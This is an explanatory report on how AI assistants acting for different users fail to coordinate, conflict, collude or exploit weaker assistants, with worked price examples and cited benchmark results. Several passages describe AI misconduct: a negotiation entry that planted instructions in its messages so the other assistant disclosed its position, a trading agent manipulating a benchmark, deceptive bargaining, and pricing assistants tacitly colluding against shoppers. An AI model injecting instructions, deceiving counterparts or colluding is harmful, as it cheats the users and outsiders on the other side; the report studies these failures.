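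Paraphrasing can also change a definition. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) summarises conflict as agents with divergent interests being "unable to reach mutually acceptable outcomes". Suppose the two assistants compromise on a third restaurant serving fusion food, which is worth only 1 to each user. Both users would accept that over eating alone, so this isn't conflict under the paraphrase, but it is under the original definition because both would have preferred sushi or pizza.

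### A bicycle sold for $92

If a seller would accept $60 for a second-hand bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100, the surplus is the $40 difference. If their assistants agree on $92, the seller gains $32, or 80% of the surplus, and the buyer gains $8. An even split would put the price at $80, so the buyer pays $12 more than that.

Both principals wanted a sale and disagreed about the price. Nobody objected to their assistants dealing with each other, and the deal harmed nobody outside it. The outcome is Pareto-efficient because a lower price would have cost the seller as much as it saved the buyer. The case is therefore not miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

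Once a sale is certain, only the price is left to settle, and the two principals' interests in the price are completely opposed. Hammond and colleagues' decision tree lists no failure for that case, even though a strong negotiator takes money from a weak one there.

The seller's 80% share doesn't prove exploitation, which requires that one assistant was more capable or better informed. The buyer may have been in a hurry or told their assistant not to haggle. A useful check is to ask what would have happened if the users had swapped assistants but kept their walk-away prices. If the bicycle would then have sold for about $68, giving the buyer the 80% share, the difference between the assistants caused the uneven split.

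A defender of the three-way division could reply that the report by Hammond and colleagues covers exploitation under its risk factors. The framework does have room for harms outside the three failure modes, since five of the report's 13 case studies, including the 2010 flash crash, illustrate only risk factors. Information asymmetry is the risk factor that most obviously fits the bicycle case. However, the report's discussion of bargaining is about deals that fall through, and the same information can make failed deals more likely and lopsided ones less likely, or the reverse.

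Suppose the seller will accept $60, and the seller's assistant makes one final offer, believing the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $70 or $100. Asking $70 gains the seller $10. Asking $100 gains $40 half the time, or $20 on average, so the assistant asks $100. Half the time the sale falls through even though there was $10 to share, and that is a conflict. Now suppose the assistant learns the buyer's limit. It asks for exactly that amount, and every sale goes through. Counting only failure modes would make this look like an improvement, even though the buyer gains nothing from any sale.

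Some versions of the bicycle sale do fit an existing heading. If the seller's assistant had hidden instructions in its messages to take over the buyer's assistant, that would fall under multi-agent security. If it had lied about the condition of the brakes, or had noticed that the buyer's assistant always raises its bid after a third refusal and exploited that, Reid and colleagues would call it deceptive bargaining. They define this category by conduct that the principals may consider unfair or that the shared rules forbid. An honest assistant that simply haggled better has no obvious place in their framework.

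Hammond and colleagues come closest to treating exploitation as conflict in a case study of a trading agent. The agent, trained to maximise profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about market conditions. Much of its profit presumably came from their losses. Under the definition of conflict, the case qualifies only if the manipulation also destroyed value, for example by putting traders off deals that would have benefited both sides.

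Another reply is that lopsided deals belong to the ethics of inequality. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) develops that concept at length and lists worse negotiated results for the weaker party among its possible effects, both between consumers and firms and between firms. Lewis Hammond is a co-author, so such results may have been left out of the failure modes deliberately, to be treated separately. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the worse-equipped agent predictably loses, and leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing inequalities.

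Inequality describes a population, though, and one sale at $92 tells us little about a population. The buyer may be richer than the seller and may have the better assistant next time. The two may pay for the same product, with one assistant set to bargain more aggressively. Sharp and colleagues count "disposition" as part of an agent's quality and note that aggression can help in a negotiation. Someone who has no assistant can also be harmed by inequality without being exploited in a deal. An incident log therefore needs to record exploitation in individual cases. If many of these entries show the same kinds of people losing, that is evidence of inequality.

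### A missing checkpoint is a condition

Celine had no chance to approve the sale of her bicycle in Anthropic's office market, either in the run where it sold for $65, which she might well have accepted, or in the run where it sold for $38. Knowing that a human checkpoint was missing isn't enough to tell what went wrong, or whether anything did, but its absence does let other harms through. A buyer who had to confirm the $92 might have refused, and Rita could have phoned Robert if her assistant had shown her the booking first.

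Reid and colleagues likewise list explicit approval by the principal before irreversible or high-value transactions as a control against deceptive bargaining, alongside cancellation periods and arbitration. A log with entries only for failures would have nowhere to record that this approval was missing, so nobody could later count how often this happened.

The checkpoint also protects users better than it protects other people, such as their customers. It lets a user stop a deal that is bad for that user, but if two shops' pricing assistants settle on a high price, the shop owners who approve the price also profit from it. This is another reason to record a missing checkpoint separately from the harm, since adding one would prevent some classes of harm much more reliably than others.

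Some people would reasonably object that losing the choice is a harm in itself, even when the deal is good, and a separate entry allows for this view. That entry should record more than yes or no, because a person can be present and still not stop anything. In 2003 the operators of an automated American missile defence system had one minute to override it. They trusted its assessment, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Hammond and colleagues recount this as a warning about automated commitments. An entry that recorded only that the system had a human override would omit that the operators did not use it.

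### Buyers' assistants that pool their demand

Suppose fifty households want the same washing machine, and their assistants approach a retailer together. The retailer usually charges $500, and each machine costs it $420, including a separate delivery. Delivering all fifty on one day cuts the cost to $380 per machine. If the two sides agree on $470, each household saves $30 and the retailer's margin rises from $80 to $90 per machine. Neither side has a reason to object, so this is ordinary cooperation.

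Now suppose the assistants agree that no household will pay more than $390, and the retailer, with few other customers, accepts. Each household saves $110, with $40 coming from the cheaper delivery and $70 from the retailer's margin, which falls to $10. The households are pleased, but the retailer, which is outside the encounter between the buyers' assistants, pays for most of their gain.

Whether the second deal is collusion depends on whose objection counts, as it does with the tenants who agree on a highest rent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) leaves the decision to the platform operator, who defines which actions harm other agents or outsiders. Reid and colleagues count coordination as collusion if the rules of the shared environment prohibit it. Both approaches are practical because someone has the authority to decide. But on the retailer's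 own website, the operator is the retailer, which would have a strong reason to forbid pooling even if the buyers were only countering its market power.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from useful coordination the "boundary problem", and suggests comparing behaviour in each market with a baseline of competitive behaviour. In the washing machine example, if rival retailers would sell the machine for $430, then the usual $500 was already above the competitive level, and a good part of the buyers' saving only corrects that. If there are no rivals, there is no obvious baseline. The paper acknowledges that in new applications of AI, nobody may know what competitive behaviour should look like.

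It also warns that agents with similar training can appear to coordinate when they are only reacting alike. Fifty assistants built on the same model might each refuse to pay more than $390 without exchanging a message, and the retailer would see much the same behaviour as if they had agreed on that limit. A log should therefore record whether the assistants communicated, who objected to the result and how much that party lost. For the second washing-machine deal, "coordinated by message; retailer objects; $70 a machine" is more informative than "collusion", and it lets whoever applies a rule decide whether the deal was collusion. Whatever the log calls it, joint buying may be judged separately under competition law.

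### One event, two classes

Two shops sell the same lamp, and each lamp costs them $60 to supply. Four shoppers each want one, and the most they will pay is $100, $90, $80 and $70. Competition keeps the price at $65, so all four buy. Then the shops' pricing assistants, each tracking the other's price, both settle on $85.

| | Price $65 | Price $85 |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps sold | 4 | 2 |
| Shops' profit | $20 | $50 |
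| Shoppers' gain | $80 | $20 |
| Combined gain | $100 | $70 |

The shops gain $30 and the shoppers lose $60. The other $30 is lost because two shoppers leave without a lamp, although each would have paid more than it cost the shop. This is tacit collusion between the two shops' assistants. It is also a conflict between a shop and a shopper who left, since a sale at $65 would have suited both.

The decision tree produces a single label because its first question is whether cooperation is desirable in the system as a whole. None of the 13 case studies that Hammond and colleagues classify has two failure modes. In a market, however, we want shops to cooperate with shoppers but not with each other. We can classify such a case by going through the five questions separately for each group of parties.

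*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) presents a harder case, a simulated online marketplace where shopping agents buy for consumers. The platform, which ranks the products, and the sellers, who write the descriptions, independently learn to exploit known biases in the agents' choices. The platform's ranking decides which products appear in the positions that trigger a bias, and the sellers' descriptions turn that attention into purchases. Together, the two strategies cost consumers more than twice as much as they would without reinforcing each other. Affonso calibrated the simulated biases to measurements of real language models, but the size of the harm in a real market remains unknown.

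Affonso calls this collusion although the platform and the sellers never agree on anything. Reid and colleagues' definition would allow for that, because it includes tacit collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* has a stricter definition, which requires the agents to communicate explicitly or implicitly, and the simulated marketplace may well not meet it. The case is more clearly one of exploitation, because two better-placed parties used the shopping agents' weaknesses against the consumers those agents served. Whether it is also collusion depends on the definition.

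### The cases mapped

Each row covers one group of parties, so the lamps appear twice. A missing checkpoint gets its own entry alongside any of these rows.

| Case | Principals' wishes | Do those affected want the cooperation? | Efficient for the principals? | Who outside pays | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rita and Robert miss each other; neither minds where they eat | Same | Yes | No | Nobody | Miscoordination |
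| Rita and Robert miss each other; she prefers sushi, he prefers pizza | Similar | Yes | No | Nobody | Conflict; miscoordination on the looser reading |
| Bicycle unsold; limits $60 and $100 | Similar | Yes | No | Nobody | Conflict |
| Bicycle sold at $92 | Similar; opposed on price | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Outside the three; exploitation if the assistants made the difference |
| Lamps at $85: the two shops | Similar | Shoppers object | Yes | Shoppers, $60 in all | Collusion |
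| Lamps at $85: a shop and a shopper who leaves | Similar | Yes | No | Nobody | Conflict |
| Washing machines at $470 | Similar | Yes | Yes | Nobody | No harm |
| Washing machines at $390 | Similar | Retailer objects | Yes | Retailer, $70 a machine | Disputed; collusion if the applicable rules forbid it |
| Platform and sellers profit from shopping agents' biases | Similar | Consumers object | Probably | Consumers | Exploitation; collusion disputed |

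### Mistakes that are easy to make

Not every failed negotiation is a conflict. If the seller of a bicycle won't go below $100 and the buyer won't go above $60, no price suits both, and walking away is the efficient outcome. To distinguish such a case from a conflict, the person keeping the log needs to know the walk-away prices, which many users never state. The instructions users gave their assistants are often the best available evidence.

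Users' instructions to their assistants can also be misleading because they may be out of date. Suppose Robert told his assistant a year ago that he likes pizza, but he now prefers sushi, as does the person he is having dinner with. The log would show two assistants with conflicting objectives, even though both people want sushi. The problem is that Robert's assistant is acting on his old preference, which could have led to the wrong dinner even if he were eating alone.

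Another mistake is to assume that assistants with the same instruction share a goal. If two assistants are each told to book the last table at eight o'clock, their interests are opposed because only one user can have it, and better communication won't change that. By contrast, Hammond and colleagues tested pairs of models that did share a goal, clearing the road for an emergency vehicle. When one model was trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones, which call for yielding to opposite sides, the pairs failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. A common rule about which side to yield to would fix this.

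Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Two petrol stations may raise their prices on the same morning because the wholesale price went up. A better test is to compare each station's price with what it would have charged if it had ignored the other, which usually requires cost data.

A lopsided deal is not a conflict just because one side is angry about it. The usual remedies for conflict help parties find an agreement they would otherwise miss, but the buyer of the $92 bicycle already had one. That buyer would have benefited from a better assistant, a chance to see the price before accepting it, or a way to undo the sale.

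## Miscoordination in scheduling and booking

Scheduling a phone call is the kind of task in which two users' interests align most closely. If Rita and Robert need to talk for half an hour this week and neither minds when, they rank all the outcomes the same way, and a missed call is miscoordination in the strict sense. More often, one of them prefers mornings or would have to move a dentist's appointment, so a missed call is miscoordination only in the looser sense. Researchers mostly test this second kind of case, in which both people care much more about meeting than about when or where.

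### Several good times and no rule for choosing

Suppose Rita and Robert are both free at 9, 11, 2 and 4 o'clock on Tuesday, and each assistant has to enter their call in its own user's calendar without consulting the other. If both assistants pick at random, they choose the same time a quarter of the time. If both take the earliest slot, or both take the latest, they always match. But if one takes the earliest and the other the latest, they never match, which is worse than picking at random.

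The driving simulations by Hammond and colleagues, with their American and Indian conventions, reproduce this last case. GPT-4 Vision, a model that can interpret images, described each traffic scene in words, and two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, chose what to do. The training created the clash by design, so the 77.5% failure rate doesn't measure how often assistants will clash in practice. The 5% failure rate without that training may be more interesting, because those copies shared enough habits to get out of the way almost every time, and the specialised training removed those habits. A hotel chain that trains a booking agent on its own house rules might lose some shared habits in the same way.

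People who meet regularly often take turns getting their first choice. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested whether models can do this in Battle of the Sexes, the game behind Rita and Robert's restaurant problem. If both players chose one option, the first player scored 10 points and the second 7. If both chose the other, the scores were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither scored. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt listed all earlier choices.

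Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, the strongest model in their study, play against a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, so they matched in only half the rounds. But when asked to predict the program's next move, it got the pattern right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only watching the game. When told to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, GPT-4 started alternating from round 5. In a follow-up experiment with 195 people, those who played against GPT-4 with this prompt matched more often than those who played against GPT-4 without it.

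### With no history, and with a bad one

Assistants can take turns only when they have earlier rounds to build on. *FAIRGAME* (2025), which describes a framework for testing models in games, reports that GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large tended to choose opposite options in the first round of a repeated Battle of the Sexes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated better from the start. All four models improved as the game went on, but by the end only Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, and Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated.

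Many bookings are one-off interactions, as when a traveller's assistant asks a guesthouse's assistant for a room and never deals with it again. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. In Battle of the Sexes, a game where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones, the models settled on the same option in only 47% of cases when they could not communicate.

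That sounds poor, but it is close to the best that two strangers can do if they think alike and have no shared cue. Suppose each assistant books its own user's favourite with probability *p*. They match only if exactly one of them gives way, so

chance of a match = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This probability is at most 1/2, at *p* = 1/2. To exceed 50%, the assistants need a difference between them that both can see, such as whose name comes first alphabetically, and both must use it to decide.

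*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of one model can find such cues by reasoning about each other. The copies knew they were playing against the same model, and they played one-shot games without exchanging messages. In two-player games, most models beat the game-theoretic baseline for such players, especially when success meant choosing the same action. However, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) did worse than the baseline in Battle of the Sexes. Two people's assistants will often come from different companies, so they would probably coordinate less well than identical copies did.

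A record of past failures can make an assistant coordinate worse than it would with no record. Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Against a program that betrayed it once and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again, unless the researchers added to the prompt that the other player could make mistakes. Refusing to cooperate is defensible in a game with a known last round, but it would be a bad response to a counterpart that missed one call because of a time-zone error.

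Newer models still rarely cooperate right after a betrayal. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 4.5% of the time after the other player betrayed it and 92.8% of the time after the other player cooperated. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 0.3% and 83.6%. These averages don't distinguish brief from lasting retaliation, because they combine games in which neither player had betrayed the other with games in which the partner was trying to restore cooperation. Affonso suspects that the Gemini 3 models keep retaliating.

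### Private calendars

When assistants exchange messages to schedule a meeting, they should reveal only what the booking requires instead of sharing whole calendars, which can show a medical appointment or a job interview. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse assistants schedule when they limit what they reveal.

In one test, five assistants each managed one person's calendar of 16 slots and had to schedule five meetings, one after another, each for three of the five people. The calendars were crowded, and some entries could not be moved. Moving any other entry carried a penalty, which was the same for every movable entry in half of the 90 tasks and varied in the other half. Every task had at least one solution. The assistants first talked, and then each separately wrote the meeting into its own user's calendar. A meeting counted only if all three had chosen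 the same slot and earlier meetings were still consistent.

Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, booked between 77% and 93% of their meetings. Zou and colleagues also ran the same tasks with older scheduling methods, which are fixed procedures that exchange structured data without a language model. To measure how much calendar information leaks, they assume an observer starts with even odds on whether each of another person's slots is taken, then add up how far the messages move those odds.

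| Fixed procedure | What each participant reveals | Meetings booked | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot, to the organiser | 100% | 12.4 |
| DSM, tuned for good schedules | Scores for a broad set of offered slots | 99–100% | 24–25 |
| SD-MAP | Only the status of proposed slots | 62–63% | About 0.1 |
| DSM, tuned for privacy | As little as possible, through narrow offers | 46–49% | 0 |

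Withholding nearly everything loses a third to a half of the meetings. But revealing more does not always help. The second procedure leaked about twice as much as the first and booked no more meetings. The language models fall between the extremes, but the comparison with IMAP is a little unfair to them because they were instructed not to share their costs and to describe difficulty only in words, while IMAP shares every number.

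GPT-5.4 Mini shows what can go wrong when assistants follow such instructions. It mentioned its user's costs or constraints in 6.3% of its messages, compared with 29.2% for the others. When costs varied, its meetings caused far more unnecessary disruption than any other model's, and the burden was the most unevenly spread. It may have followed the instructions more literally. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the lowest excess cost, so discretion doesn't have to produce bad schedules. An assistant needs to tell the others that a slot would be hard to free up, but not why. Zou and colleagues found no case in which a model revealed what a private entry was about.

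### Many assistants, one slot

Sometimes the assistants need to choose *different* things. Suppose a hairdresser has ten free slots on Saturday, and ten customers each send an assistant to book any one of them. If every assistant asks for a random slot, each slot has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of getting no requests, so on average only 6.5 slots fill in the first round. If the assistants all run on the same model and all ask for the earliest free slot each round, only one succeeds at a time. Filling the ten slots then takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 requests, although ten would have been enough.

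When two assistants need to keep out of each other's way, they face what game theorists call an anti-coordination game. This is one of the two kinds of two-player game in which the open-weight models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* fell below the baseline. Most models also fell below it when the players were in teams and had three actions to choose from. Assistants that reason similarly find it easier to meet but harder to avoid each other. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), a study of agents that compete for a limited resource, reports that stronger models can make the result worse for the group.

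Real booking systems reduce the problem by accepting the first request and refusing the rest, but after each refusal an assistant has to check its user's calendar again, and possibly contact other people's assistants, to find another time. An assistant that expects refusals has a reason to reserve several slots at once and cancel later, as in the example of the user who holds a table at every restaurant in town. The customers' interests then conflict, and better communication alone will not solve the problem.

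### Messages that go round in circles

Two polite assistants can keep asking each other what would suit best without either proposing a time. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a series of case studies of agents that people tried to lead astray, includes the best documented loop of this general kind. It began with a false alarm, in which two agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and took one of them down. It turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more.

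The researchers next tried four times to cause a loop on the chat platform Discord. In one attempt, someone other than the owner asked an agent called Ash to contact another agent, Flux, and compare notes on their recent projects. Flux saw its own messages labelled with its user ID and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. Not every attempt produced a loop, but all used far more computing than the task needed. The longest exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

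That comes to fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, or perhaps ten pages of text. A loop this slow is unlikely to add noticeably to anyone's bill. For scheduling, the lost time would matter more than the cost, because the meeting date could pass before the assistants agreed on it. The two agents had the same owner, who could stop both of them. If the assistants belonged to strangers, either user could end the loop by switching off their own assistant, but only if they noticed it, and the other user might then be left waiting for an answer.

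### Booked on one side only

Robert's assistant writes "Thursday at 3 works", meaning that Robert is free then. Rita's assistant reads this as acceptance and adds the call to her calendar. Robert's assistant waits for a formal invitation, which never comes, and on Thursday Rita calls Robert while he is in another meeting. The assistants failed to arrange the call even though they exchanged messages and both users would have been happy with the time. This is worse for Rita than not reaching an agreement, because she kept the time free and may have turned down something else.

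More confirmations reduce the risk of miscoordination but can't remove it. If Rita's assistant asks Robert's to confirm, Robert's can't verify that its confirmation arrived, so it might ask for a confirmation of that, and so on. Computer scientists call this the Two Generals' Problem, and it has no complete solution when any message can get lost. In practice, both sides can accept a single shared record as final, such as a calendar invitation or the restaurant's booking list, but two assistants that chat in plain language may not have one.

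The risk that someone's calendar is wrong grows with the number of people. If each participant's assistant independently records the agreed time correctly 95% of the time, all the entries will be correct in about 86% of three-person meetings (0.95³) and 60% of ten-person meetings. Zou and colleagues' models had a success rate close to the three-person figure, but this doesn't prove that mistaken entries caused their failures, because the rate doesn't distinguish meetings that one person recorded wrongly from meetings on which nobody agreed.

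### Does capability cure it?

Hammond and colleagues predict that miscoordination will become rarer as AI systems improve, mainly because agents can communicate. They allow for exceptions, such as decisions that leave no time to talk, or privacy rules that limit what agents may disclose. Agents also have to recognise that they need to coordinate, which may not be obvious in unfamiliar situations.

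GPT-4 could already identify the turn-taking pattern that it failed to follow, and a newer model that reasons before it answers may well act on such a pattern without a special prompt. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that reasoning agents can reach stable strategies in repeated games without having trained together. Its experiments use two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. But the paper predicts that agents will reach a particular cooperative arrangement, such as taking turns, only once "equilibrium-selection frictions are reduced". Something must first help them settle on the same arrangement, which is the hard part of the problem.

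Several comparisons between models show little benefit from capability. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, a model's size did not predict its success. Affonso found coordination rates between 62% and 85% across 25 models, from cheap, small ones to the strongest available in early 2026, with no systematic difference between developers. These rates are averages over six games, including matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, and the strongest models played only against fixed strategies, once per condition. In Zou and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash each booked 86% of their meetings when all errands cost the same to move. When costs varied, Pro booked 82% and Flash 79%.

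These results are weaker evidence against Hammond and colleagues than they seem. The one-shot games forbid messages, so players can't use the ability that Hammond and colleagues' prediction depends on. In Zou and colleagues' test, different models shared each task, so one weak participant could spoil a meeting for two strong ones, which must have narrowed the gaps between models.

IMAP, a fixed procedure, booked every meeting without any intelligence because everyone followed the same steps and sent the organiser the same kind of information. The fixed procedure in which participants withheld the most information failed about half the time. Capability therefore does not limit two assistants that are allowed to share what they know and agree on how to share it. When assistants are not allowed to share what they know, a better model can only make better guesses.

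Exchanging messages does not always help agents coordinate when their preferences differ. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages consistently improved cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to reduce it in Battle of the Sexes. The agents may have used the messages to insist on their own preferred outcome. The experiment ran Battle of the Sexes fewer times, so this result needs repeating with current models.

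Hammond and colleagues are probably right about simple bookings between two assistants, where a small fix was enough to correct even GPT-4's failure. Larger groups, private calendars and one-off meetings between strangers will need shared rules, regardless of who builds the models.

### Measuring it

The basic measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of needed bookings that end with the same entry for every party. Requests with no possible solution shouldn't count as failures, but identifying them requires seeing everyone's calendar. Test designers avoid this problem by generating the calendars themselves. *MASBench* (2026) divides five days into ten-minute units, blocks out sleep and meals, fills 30% to 60% of each agent's schedule with random activities, and lists every 20-minute window when all the agents are free.

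Zou and colleagues score a task's difficulty by dividing the number of workable ways to place the meetings by the number of possible ways. Two meetings can go into four slots in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, so if three of those work, the score is 0.25. A lower score means a harder task. Reporting the agreement rate at each level of difficulty prevents an assistant from looking good only because its test calendars were empty.

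*Rounds to agreement* shows how much effort a booking took and when assistants get stuck in loops. The count should include failed bookings, because otherwise an assistant that gives up early will look efficient. Fewer messages don't necessarily mean a better result. When all errands cost the same, Qwen 3.6 Plus sent the fewest messages per meeting (2.96), yet its excess cost was more than twice that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which sent 3.21.

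Double bookings need to be counted separately, because two assistants can agree on a time that one user has already promised to someone else. Zou and colleagues' software checks every change against the calendar and rejects invalid ones, so their test can't measure how often an assistant would double-book without that check. The simplest way to find bookings recorded on only one user's calendar is to compare both calendars after the assistants have finished.

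The last measure is the *loss against the best joint outcome*. Suppose the best meeting time would inconvenience Rita by 1 point, because she would have to move a short errand, and Robert by 0. Their assistants instead choose a time that inconveniences Robert by 3 points and Rita by 0. The joint loss is 3 − 1 = 2. Zou and colleagues calculate each person's excess separately and count any saving as zero, which gives 3 for Robert and 0 for Rita. These figures show who bears the burden, but their sum overstates the pair's loss.

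Missed meetings distort this measure in the other direction, because a meeting that never happens displaces nothing. Assistants that fail to book meetings therefore appear to displace little. To correct for this in one analysis, Zou and colleagues add a penalty for each missed meeting, based on the gap between the worst and the best complete schedule.

All of these numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. An assistant that books 85% of its meetings does far better than random choice among 16 slots, but worse than IMAP, which booked every meeting with two messages each.

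## Exploitation of weaker assistants

Two users whose assistants arrange a phone call mostly want the same thing. When the assistants bargain over a price, the user with the less skilled or less informed assistant pays more or receives less. This is exploitation even if neither assistant lies or breaks a rule, and the user who loses may be content with the deal.

### How one assistant gains on another

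A weaker assistant sometimes starts from a worse price. In Project Deal, the office market where the folding bicycle was sold, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a smaller model in two of the four runs. When the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented the seller of a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. When the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented the same seller, it asked for $40 and settled for $35. The final prices differed by $30, and the asking prices had already differed by $20.

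An assistant can also work out the other user's walk-away price, perhaps from the bids alone. Suppose a buyer's assistant offers $50, then $60, $65 and $67.50. Each raise is half the previous one, so the bids are approaching $70, and the seller's assistant can hold out for about that much.

An assistant can also learn the other side's budget by asking for it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated negotiations between buyers' and sellers' assistants over cars, electronics and property. The buyers' assistants were told not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it early when the seller asked. Sellers then moved their offers towards that figure, even when it was above the list price, and the buyers accepted without objecting, so some paid more than the list price.

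Businesses can gain more by answering first than by offering a better product. Researchers at Microsoft built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which customers' assistants look for businesses, compare proposals and pay. The models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, and the researchers put the advantage of speed over quality at 10 to 30 times. When a better proposal arrives later, the customer loses the extra value and the business that made it loses the sale. Within a single negotiation, the first number can also pull later offers towards it, an effect called anchoring. Liang and Xu cite a 2025 study by Hasija and Castillo in which assistants acting as buyers used anchoring to outdo those acting as suppliers.

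The best evidence on persuasion comes from a competition in which every assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write the instructions, then set every entry against every other in negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu report that a later version covers 182,812.

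Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate each entry's instructions for warmth and for dominance. Warm assistants thanked their counterparts more, used more positive language and reached more deals. They also earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm assistants claimed less and dominant ones more. Dominant assistants hedged less and asked more direct questions, which may have helped them collect information.

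The competition entry that claimed the most value used a method with no human equivalent. It planted instructions in its messages, which the other assistant took for commands and obeyed by disclosing its bargaining position. Whenever the entry then received a worse offer than it knew was available, it asked a mild question from a well-known negotiation method, roughly "How am I supposed to do that?" The assistants it negotiated with rated the experience poorly, placing it in the bottom 4% of entries on that measure. These ratings counted towards the final result, so they hurt the entry in the competition, but nobody collects them in a one-off sale between strangers. The entry's author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

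GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and newer ones may resist planted instructions better. The entry with the best combined results suggests a defence that doesn't depend on the model. Its assistant was instructed to work out its own priorities, its limits and the other side's likely aims before making an offer, and to keep this analysis from the other side. The assistant reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, and the other assistants still rated it among the most pleasant to deal with.

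### Losses in simulated shops

Zhu and colleagues collected 100 real products with their list prices and had GPT-4o estimate each one's wholesale cost. The buyer's and seller's assistants both knew the list price, but only the seller's knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's knew the budget. The budget was set at five levels, from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Nine models, from the old GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, played both buyer and seller against each other and against themselves. Each pair negotiated over 50 products at all five budgets, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

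Zhu and colleagues measured how much worse a user does with a weaker assistant, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak ones. They compared only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Discount from list price | Price compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
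| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |

Zhu and colleagues report that weak sellers earn 9.5% less on average and weak buyers pay roughly 2% more. Both figures are percentages of the price, and a seller's profit is only a small part of the price. Suppose a car costs a dealer $25,000 and two equally good assistants settle on $28,000. If the dealer's assistant is weaker and the price is 9.5% lower, the car sells for $25,340 and the dealer's profit falls from $3,000 to $340. Reading "earn 9.5% less" as a 9.5% drop in profit would therefore greatly underestimate the harm.

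Property also dominates the dollar averages behind the last column, since the average payment was about $1.4 million. The discounts show the same pattern, and they don't depend on how expensive each product is.

In this experiment, a weak assistant cost sellers much more than buyers. When GPT-3.5 acted for the seller, the discounts obtained by the best and worst buyer models differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 acted for the buyer, the discounts given by the best and worst seller models differed by 14.9 points. One likely reason is that bargaining started from the list price, so a buyer who did badly still paid about the advertised price, while a seller who did badly could end up selling at or below wholesale cost. Someone who uses a free assistant to sell a used car to a dealer's buying agent could therefore lose more than someone who uses a free assistant to shop.

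When six versions of Qwen2.5 bargained with each other, the larger ones obtained higher prices as sellers and larger discounts as buyers. However, harder bargaining did not always bring in more total profit. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but made too few sales to benefit from it, while GPT-4.1 balanced profit per sale against number of sales and earned 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

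Some errors cost users money no matter how strong the other assistant is. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with about 3% for o3 and o4-mini and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. This happened only when the budget was below the list price. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.9% of cases, and in 18.5% when the buyer's budget was at its lowest. Some weaker models, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept pressing for a discount as buyers after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out.

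Another error affected buyers with large budgets, whose assistants tended to accept the first price within the budget. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. Zhu and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of bargaining effort. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price needs a discount to close a deal within budget. A cleaner test would compare only budgets at or above the list price.

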